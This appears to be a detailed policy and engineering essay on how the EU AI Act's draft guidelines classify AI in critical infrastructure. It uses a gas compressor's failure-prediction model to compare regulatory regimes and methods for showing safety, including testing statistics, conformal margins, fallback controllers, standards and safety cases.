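The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They explain how it interprets the classification rules but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The final version had not appeared by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sums up the draft's approach to point 2 in three conditions. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve a listed type of infrastructure, and its user must be a "critical entity". Governments designate critical entities under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another, even if the same number of people live next to each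 company's compressor station.

The draft interprets "safety component" narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing a start-up, triggering a safe stop or supervising other safety equipment. Software that only informs, supports or optimises doesn't qualify. An assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

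The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting energy demand, where other systems handle safety |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without triggering any change |
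| Water and gas | Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting the maintenance needs of a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Data centres and heating plants | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Patrolling a heating plant with robots that can only detect problems |

Demand forecasting is an easy case because a forecast doesn't protect anything. Several other examples are hard to reconcile with the rules. For example, the Commission excludes the patrol robots because they can only detect, even though detecting a dangerous condition is the first safety function on its list.

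Grid anomaly detection appears in both the high-risk and the excluded examples. It is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but excluded when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only informs that person's decision. Both descriptions could fit the same system. Another example excludes a program that warns the control room of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads. TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends remedies for overloaded lines, could plausibly fit either category.

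The Commission also excludes a program that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid. It accepts that errors in the forecast can affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the program and potential harm. The exclusion therefore depends heavily on what counts as "direct", since harm from bad advice almost always passes through somebody's decision.

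### Why the compressor falls out

The compressor meets the condition on infrastructure because the draft includes gas transmission, and its owner may well be a critical entity. But the model isn't a safety component on the Commission's reading. The Commission excludes the draft's only gas example, a predictive-maintenance tool that analyses a pipeline's operating data, because the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. The compressor's model does much the same job, and separate equipment can shut the machine down whatever the model estimates.

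The answer would probably change if the owner let the model stop the compressor automatically when it detected danger, because the draft lists a safe stop among its safety functions.

The classification could also change if the owner stopped inspecting the seals every month and inspected them only when the model's estimate exceeded 5%. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that would directly endanger people if ignored. If the estimate stayed at 2% while a seal wore out, nobody would open the machine. The independent safety system would still limit the damage, so it isn't clear how the Commission would classify this arrangement.

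The July amendments strengthen the case for including it. A new paragraph of Article 6 excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes, but the next paragraph includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission treats missed warnings and gradual loss of accuracy as malfunctions, and it treats keeping a product in an unsafe state as endangerment. In its chapter on infrastructure, the Commission considers only whether a system performs a safety function. The amendments came later and apply to the whole Act, so the final guidelines may have to give more weight to the consequences of failure.

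Even if a model is not classed as high-risk, its owner must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the European Parliament and Council have made clear that the owner need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Ordinary safety law and product liability also still apply to the pipeline and its equipment.

### Whether a human decision-maker changes the class

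The compressor's operator makes the final decision, but that isn't why the model escapes high-risk status. According to the European Commission, classification depends on what a system is for, which human involvement can't change. High-risk status itself requires human oversight, so it would be odd if oversight removed that status.

The two positions are mostly compatible. A program that shuts down a compressor when it detects escaping gas remains a safety component if an operator has to approve the shutdown, because its purpose hasn't changed. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for gas isn't a safety component, whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

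Classification is harder when the advice concerns danger. If the compressor's model triggered a shutdown at 10%, it would be performing a safety function, but if it only displayed 10% and a written procedure required the operator to stop the machine, the Commission would probably call it supportive. The model and the threshold are the same in both cases, and the main difference is that a person stops the machine. The same problem arises with the outage warning, which the Commission excludes partly because the system doesn't act by itself.

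A better test would be what protection remains if the advice is wrong. If other equipment and routine checks would still catch the danger in time, the model is an extra precaution. The model is part of the protection if the operator has no independent way to notice the danger, whether or not a person takes the final action. This test would keep the Commission's principle and give more consistent answers for grid anomalies.

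The Act also exempts systems that fall within Annex III but only do narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than that. Suppliers who use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. A supplier whose product isn't a safety component appears to have neither duty, so an authority may never learn that the product exists.

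### Should so much decision support escape?

The strongest argument for the narrow reading is that a new warning added to existing protection should leave people no worse off if it fails. Strict duties also cost money, so if every advisory tool were classed as high-risk, some owners would keep their old fixed alarms, and failures that a learned model could have predicted would still happen. Engineers and regulators already have methods for checking shutdown equipment, which matters more in an emergency than the maintenance forecast.

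This argument depends on people behaving as they did before the tool was introduced. In the flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with a monitoring aid missed events that the aid failed to flag. An owner may also cut inspections to save money, since avoiding unnecessary ones is one of the main attractions of predictive maintenance. The protection that justified the exclusion can then weaken while the legal class stays the same.

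Independent equipment also limits the consequences of a failure but does not prevent all of them. In the compressor example, one failure in 20 kills someone. If that figure already accounts for the emergency shutdown, an average of one person dies for every 20 failures that a poor model misses and a better one would have caught.

Another objection is that classification starts from the supplier's description of the product's purpose. The European Commission limits this by looking at sales material and technical documents as well as the terms of use. A supplier can't advertise a model as protection against explosions and then exclude safety uses in the terms. But it can truthfully call the same model a maintenance-planning tool, even though the compressor poses the same risk to people living nearby.

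The narrow reading is defensible for the full set of duties as long as independent protection and routine checks remain in place. Having almost no AI-specific duties for the systems it excludes is harder to defend. Logging the estimates, sharing test results with customers and reporting known failures would cost little compared with a 200,000 euro stop, and would let someone notice if a supposedly extra precaution had become the only one.

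### Dates, standards and machinery

The main duties for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished. European Parliament Research therefore expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of its *AI Act* (2025).

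A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For private companies, this creates an incentive to avoid large updates. A learned model often needs updating as machines and sensors change, but an update large enough to count as a significant design change triggers the full duties.

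Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into technical specifications. A supplier who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a set that includes standards on logging, transparency and human oversight. They released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. The July 2026 regulation still described the standards as delayed. Someone buying a system now can ask that it meet the Act's requirements, but has no official measure of whether an operator's screen does so.

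The July amendments moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the changes, says the protection was moved, not dropped. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those developed for the AI Act. The draft guidelines of May 2026 still describe the earlier arrangement.

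The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Machinery with such functions must stay within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and remain correctable at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to store those data for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum for logs. The term "self-evolving" is a better fit for a model that keeps learning than for one that stops learning before sale. These rules would matter for a robot that detects people and slows down, but probably not for the compressor's maintenance estimates.

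### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners including agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers advisory tools as well as systems that act, so the compressor's owner can't claim the model is outside its scope because it only supports decisions.

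The agencies warn that people may be unable to work out why a model reached a decision, which makes errors harder to diagnose. They treat this as a risk for the owner to manage and don't prescribe a particular method of explanation. They are more definite about language models, which they say almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in operational technology. Under this advice, a language model could find a page in the compressor's manual but shouldn't decide whether to keep the machine running.

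The agencies keep people responsible for safety and recommend involving them in important decisions. They warn that operators who depend on AI can lose skills. Owners should provide failsafes so that an AI fault doesn't stop the process or make it dangerous, and should include AI failures in their emergency plans. For the compressor, this means staff can switch the model off and continue with fixed alarms and inspections.

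These recommendations are sound, and their advice on failsafes is more practical than the AI Act's general duties. But they come mainly from cybersecurity agencies and set no numerical limits for reliability or response time. Two owners could therefore both claim to keep a "human in the loop" even if one gave its operator six hours to decide and the other gave ten minutes.

### Aviation and nuclear power

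Aviation regulators match their requirements more closely to what a system does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper, which distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and advanced automation. EASA expects more evidence for systems that are more autonomous or could cause more harm if they failed.

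EASA also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use in time during operations, while engineers, authorities and accident investigators need enough detail to examine the system before approval or after an event. The concept paper covers models trained on fixed data before use and leaves reinforcement learning for later work, so it would have offered little guidance on a controller such as the one at ENEOS Materials.

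This graded approach avoids the sharp boundary in the Commission's draft because an assistant gets lighter requirements instead of being excluded. But it may suit aviation better than smaller industries. Aircraft manufacturers already submit extensive evidence to a specialised authority, while a company that sells software to twenty compressor stations may never have done so.

EASA's proposals don't bind anyone until the relevant authorities adopt them. Even then, companies can usually comply in another way if they show that it meets the underlying rule. The July amendments, however, require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components in aviation.

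The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under these principles, how much scrutiny an AI system needs depends on how serious the consequences of its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. A program that sorts maintenance reports needs less scrutiny than one that influences reactor control. The regulators also want developers to consider human factors, manage the system throughout its life, and use established nuclear engineering principles where these still fit.

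In practice, the nuclear paper mainly shows licence holders what their regulators will probably ask. It creates no new legal requirements; the legal force comes from the licence. This gives stronger protection than the compressor's neighbours have, because a nuclear regulator can question an advisory system without first deciding whether it is a "safety component" under the AI Act.

| Rules or guidance | Binding? | Does it cover advice to an operator? |
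|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the system is high-risk |
| Commission's draft guidelines | No | They exclude much of it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027, with further AI rules by August 2028 | Mainly if the AI performs a safety function |
| Allied guidance on operational technology | No | Yes |
| EASA's AI proposals | Not as proposals | Yes, with requirements that depend on the risk |
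| Joint nuclear principles | No, but nuclear licences are | Yes |

An owner can make voluntary requirements binding on its supplier by putting them in the purchase contract. The European Commission's draft mentions this option for critical entities that don't want to disclose their status, but any buyer can use it. The compressor's owner could demand the logging, instructions and oversight functions described in Articles 12 to 14, and a switch that disables the model without stopping the machine. The owner would also have to specify what the Act leaves open, such as the log's exact contents, a ten-year retention period and the two-minute test with operators. The neighbours aren't parties to the contract, so they would still depend on the owner to enforce it.

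## How safety is shown when a model cannot be fully explained

The compressor's owner can demand logs, instructions and an off switch from the supplier, but none of these shows that the model's advice is safe to follow. Nobody can check a large neural network rule by rule, so the owner needs another kind of proof or has to do without the model.

### The argument that safety needs an explanation

Some engineers would not use a model that nobody can explain, because they consider it unsafe. They argue that people can use a machine safely only if they know when it will fail, and that they can learn this only from an explanation of how it works. They think a record of past successes is not enough, because the next case may differ from all the earlier ones.

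The argument for explanation is strongest for situations that nobody has tested. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can calculate whether it will carry a heavier lorry than any that has crossed it, but nobody can calculate this just from knowing that 10,000 lighter lorries crossed safely.

People can use a machine safely without knowing when it will fail. A pipeline company can't predict which pressure sensor will fail next, but it knows roughly how often they fail, so it can fit three at a critical point and act on a reading that two of them agree on. An explanation doesn't guarantee safety either. Boeing's engineers could read every rule in the MCAS software, yet it contributed to two crashes, partly because they had misjudged how crews would respond.

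The argument therefore means that the owner of an unexplained model must find other grounds for trusting it in untested conditions, but it doesn't justify a general ban on such models.

### Alex John London's case for tested reliability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that careful testing can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trusting convincing explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when causal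 knowledge is this poor, because less accurate models miss more disease.

Under his testing standard, regulators would allow a system only for the specific tasks on which it had proved accurate. Developers would test it on several data sets, look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, compare it with normal care in trials on new patients, and repeat the checks as medical practice changes.

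One of London's examples has a close parallel in industry. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. London replies to the network's critics that its forecast was right for patients who receive standard care, but that using it to decide who needs that care would be a mistake.

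An explanation could reveal a danger that a test on past data would miss. Suppose the compressor model's training records include an older type of machine that seldom failed because crews always stopped it early. The model would learn to rate this type as low-risk. It would pass a test on the old records, and its forecasts would stay correct until the owner relied on them and ended the early stops. An engineer who could read the model might notice that it rated the older type as lower-risk, and ask why.

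London's argument also applies less directly to machines than to drugs. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to justify a design by explaining it. A compressor is between the two, because engineers can calculate the heat in a bearing but can't predict exactly when a worn seal will fail. An owner who ignored the known physics would give up evidence that doctors often lack.

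*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. The same distinction makes sense in a control room, as long as the operator has a real chance of noticing an error in the advice.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

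Testing can support modest claims about reliability, but strong ones soon require more tests than a plant can provide. Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to work a demand. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each demand, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%, so

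$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the owner needs 2,995 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,740.

For the compressor's model, a demand is a developing failure that the model should warn about. At the usual 2% risk per 72 hours, one machine would have about 2.4 demands a year. The table shows how long it would take to collect the evidence. The safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 4 and come from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems.

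| Claimed failure rate per demand | Corresponding level | Demands without a failure | Time on one compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 12 years |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 123 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | about 1,230 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | about 12,300 years |

A supplier with records from 20 similar compressors could support the first claim in about seven months, but would still need 62 years for the third. Systems that control equipment continuously are harder to test. Showing that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, of operation without a dangerous failure.

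These figures also assume that the tests reflect the conditions the system will operate in. Suppose the model passes 3,000 tests and the owner then fits bearings from a new maker. If 5% of future failures involve the new bearings and the model misses half of those, it misses 2.5% of all failures, 25 times the rate the owner claimed. The tests were accurate only for the old bearings. Retraining causes a similar problem because the earlier tests were of a different model.

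The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 ties the test data to a list of hazards. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Developers check that the data include every dangerous scenario on the list, cover its reasonable variations, and are large and diverse enough. They also check that small changes in the input don't overturn the result. Developers can sensibly include rare but serious events more often than they occur naturally, but the pass rate then no longer measures how often the model will fail in use.

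A simulator can produce 3,000 failures in an afternoon, but they count as evidence only to the extent that the simulated machine fails like the real one. A simulator that does not model the oil filter, for example, cannot show what happens when the filter clogs. TR 5469 therefore describes checks of the simulator itself, including comparisons with physical tests.

London's standard is therefore realistic for a model that makes modest predictions about common events in stable conditions. When failures are rare or conditions change, the owner has to arrange the installation so that it depends less on the model being right.

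### Permitted conditions and unfamiliar readings

The first step is to state the conditions under which people may use the model. For the compressor, these might be a speed between 80% and 95% of maximum, oil between 40°C and 60°C, one of two named bearing types, and sensors calibrated in the past six months. Outside these limits, the screen shows no estimate and the operator relies on fixed alarms. The owner needs test data from the whole range and an automatic check on each limit.

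Such limits fail when an important condition isn't on the list or has no sensor, as with the clogged filter. They can also miss readings that are each normal but form a combination new to the model. Suppose the two thermometers on the bearing usually agree to within about 1°C, and both normally read between 60°C and 90°C. If one sticks at 70°C while the other reaches 85°C, neither reading breaks a limit, but they differ by 15°C.

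A detector of unfamiliar inputs looks for such combinations by measuring how far the current readings are from the training data, taking into account how the sensors normally vary together. It would catch the stuck thermometer before the model relying on that thermometer understated the risk. But two thermometers that failed together at 70°C would look normal to the detector.

The detector also needs a threshold. If it flagged 1% of ordinary readings and checked once a minute, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore it. A machine that is breaking down in a new way will also produce unfamiliar readings, so the detector should warn the operator that the model's estimate can't be relied on and that someone needs to inspect the machine, rather than just hide the estimate.

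Running several models and comparing their answers can also help. If two models each missed one failure in 100, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one failure in 10,000. But models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, and if those records contain no winter failures, all of them may miss the first one that occurs. TR 5469 lists ways to make the models differ, such as using separate teams, training data and sensors.

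### A safety margin for a temperature forecast

A neural network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so the score can't be treated as a probability until someone has compared it with actual outcomes. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 9% chance happen about 9% of the time. Confirming this takes a lot of data. If 18 of 200 machines with an estimate of 9% failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Two hundred cases are therefore too few to support the owner's choice between a threshold of 8% and one of 10%. Narrowing the range to one percentage point either side would take about 3,100 cases.

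Conformal prediction is a way to turn past errors into a margin without knowing how the model works. Suppose a second model forecasts the bearing's temperature six hours ahead, and the compressor shuts down above 95°C. The owner takes 19 earlier forecasts that played no part in training and records how far the real temperature exceeded each one. In order, the errors in °C are:

−4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9

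For $n$ past errors and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% guarantee, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, and the 18th error is 5°C. If tonight's forecast is 88°C, the upper bound is 93°C, below the shutdown limit. For 95%, $k$ is 19, the margin is 9°C and the bound is 97°C, above the limit. A 99% guarantee is impossible with fewer than 99 past forecasts.

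The following reasoning does not require an explanation of the model. If tonight resembles the earlier nights, tonight's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 earlier errors is therefore at least 18 in 20.

The guarantee fails if tonight doesn't resemble the 19 earlier nights, for example if a clogged filter makes the bearing heat faster than it did on any of them. The guarantee is also an average over all nights. If the machine is in trouble on one night in 20, the bound could be wrong on every one of those nights and still be right more than 90% of the time. Owners should calibrate separately for difficult conditions where they have enough data, but these conditions usually have the fewest records.

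### A simple controller in reserve

A learned controller that acts on the equipment needs protection that works without an operator. Engineers can pair it with a simple controller that they have verified by traditional methods, and with a monitor that switches control between the two. The learned controller runs the process efficiently in normal conditions, and the simple one takes over when the process nears a limit.

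The monitor must switch from the learned controller to the simple one early enough to keep the equipment within its limits. Suppose the learned controller sets a compressor's speed, and the bearing can heat up by at most 2°C a minute. The monitor takes half a minute to react, and the simple controller needs three minutes to stop the rise. The temperature could climb by 7°C in that time, so the monitor must be set to switch at 88°C to keep the bearing within 95°C.

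Alternatively, the monitor can restrict the learned controller gradually. One method, called a barrier function, permits a temperature $T$ to rise only as fast as the remaining distance to the limit allows:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \kappa\,(95 - T)$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.2 per minute, the bearing is allowed to heat up by 2°C a minute at 85°C but only 0.2°C a minute at 94°C. A command that would break this rule is replaced by the nearest command that obeys it.

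Both methods depend on the assumed heating rate. If a damaged bearing can heat up by 4°C a minute, a switch at 88°C comes too late. Both methods also fail if the monitor reads the same stuck thermometer as the learned controller. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so tight that the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter, and the owner gains nothing from it. A system with no reliably safe state, such as a heavily loaded power grid, may have no suitable simple controller.

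### A safety system that the model can't touch

An independent safety system needs its own sensors, logic and valves, with settings that the model can't change. Engineers can then test the safety system with established methods, even if the model is a neural network.

Suppose a learned controller brings the compressor into a dangerous state once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one demand in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years. But if 5% of the dangerous states start with a fault that also disables the safety system, such as a blocked pressure line that the controller and safety system share, those cases alone would cause an accident about once in 200 years. Shared parts therefore affect the accident rate far more than further improvements to the safety system would.

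The learned controller can also trigger the safety system more often. If it saves energy by running closer to the limits and causes a dangerous state once a year instead of once every ten years, accidents become ten times as frequent even though the safety system is unchanged. The owner should compare how often the safety system acts before and after installing the model. The safety system protects only against the dangers it was designed for. It can isolate the gas after a seal fails, but it can't prevent a needless shutdown that leaves a town without heating.

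### What functional-safety standards say about learned models

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment meant to keep a process safe. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which result from design mistakes. A model's wrong answers are systematic, since the same model usually repeats a mistake when given the same readings.

The standard limits systematic failures mainly through disciplined development. Engineers write down each safety requirement, trace it to a part of the program and test that part. In a learned model, the training data largely replace the written requirements, and engineers may be unable to trace a requirement to a particular part of the model. Adding examples to correct one weakness can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

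TR 5469 reviews the software techniques in IEC 61508 and finds that many still apply, including failure analysis and black-box testing. Others suit only the ordinary code around the model. For example, IEC 61508 includes tests that exercise every branch of a program, but a neural network typically has no branches, so one input could meet this requirement while showing almost nothing about safety.

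The report sorts AI by technology and by use. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no sufficient methods are known. A deep neural network is likely to be in class II or III. At usage level A, the AI is inside a safety system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and at level D it has no influence on safety.

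The compressor's model would probably be at level C, because its advice changes how often the safety system has to act. If it triggered the shutdown itself, it would move to level A. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude much of this indirect influence from the AI Act's high-risk category, whereas TR 5469 treats it as a reason for extra safety requirements. TR 5469 also restricts models that keep learning during operation to level D. This restriction is sound because every update would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

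A technical report doesn't impose requirements, so ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period for a draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

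IEC 61508 is also being revised. The edition in force dates from 2010, and voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the main changes to part 1, but IEC's summary of the software part doesn't mention machine learning.

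The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still receive a safety integrity level. If the final text keeps this wording, a neural network supplier will first have to show that extra methods can make the network safe enough for class II.

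### A safety case for the compressor's model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the compressor, the main claim could be that people are at least as safe with the model's advice added as they were before, with fixed alarms and monthly inspections. The table divides this claim into smaller ones and shows whether an explanation of the model's output would help prove each one.

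| Claim | Main evidence | Role of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People stay protected if the advice is wrong | Tests of the independent safety system; alarms and inspections still in place | Decoration |
| An estimate of 9% means a risk of about 9% | Outcomes of past estimates | Decoration |
| The model misses fewer than one failure in ten | 29 failures on machines it never trained on, none missed | Decoration |
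| The model doesn't rely on something irrelevant, such as the contract date | Runs of the model with that input changed | Evidence, once those runs confirm it |
| Operators notice a faulty sensor in time | The simulator test with 20 operators | Evidence only through the test result |
| The owner notices if the model gets worse | Quarterly comparison of estimates with failures | Weak evidence, as a change in the attributions can be an early sign |

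An attribution chart adds no support to the claims in the first three rows. For example, a chart that attributes tonight's risk to vibration doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The chart is evidence for the claim in the fourth row, which is about what the model uses, but only if it is true to the model and only for the cases that someone has examined. TR 5469 similarly says that understanding some of a neural network's layers can't establish safe behaviour, because the unexplained layers may undo it.

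A fully readable model would change the table more, because engineers could check the fourth claim directly for every possible input. They would still need the other five kinds of evidence.

On this evidence, the owner could justify using the model as an additional warning, but not cancelling inspections, which the first claim depends on. A test with 29 failures also can't rule out a miss rate of almost one in ten, which is acceptable for an extra precaution but far too high for the only one.

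Safety cases can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people had assumed from the start that it was safe to fly. The compressor's owner could reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false, and by recording the doubts that remain, including the model's lack of a sensor on the oil supply.

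### What York's AMLAS method adds

A general safety case gives little guidance on how to justify a learned component. Researchers at the University of York provided much of this guidance in 2021 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the safety case.

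The main benefit is a traceable link between a danger in the plant and a property of the data. The compressor's owner might start by requiring that the operator receive a warning at least 12 hours before a seal fails. The model's estimate must then exceed 8% by that time in at least 90% of failures, including those with one stuck thermometer. The data must therefore include enough seal failures, some from winter and some with faulty sensors. A separate team tests the finished model on records its developers have never seen. After installation, the owner checks that the assumptions still hold, for instance that nobody has fitted a new type of bearing.

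This partly restores the traceability that learned models lack, but it can't show that training gave the model the intended behaviour. AMLAS also doesn't set the 12 hours or the 90%, which have to come from an analysis of the whole plant. If the requirement is weak, a supplier who follows every stage will still produce a well-organised safety argument, but the model will be poor.

In 2023, Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network. They limited the system to simple road conditions and added a detector that rejects unfamiliar camera images, so the safety case includes several of the protections a compressor would need. However, SMIRK runs only in a simulator. The compressor's owner would have to add evidence from a real machine and revise the safety case whenever sensor drift or replaced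 parts changed the model's inputs.
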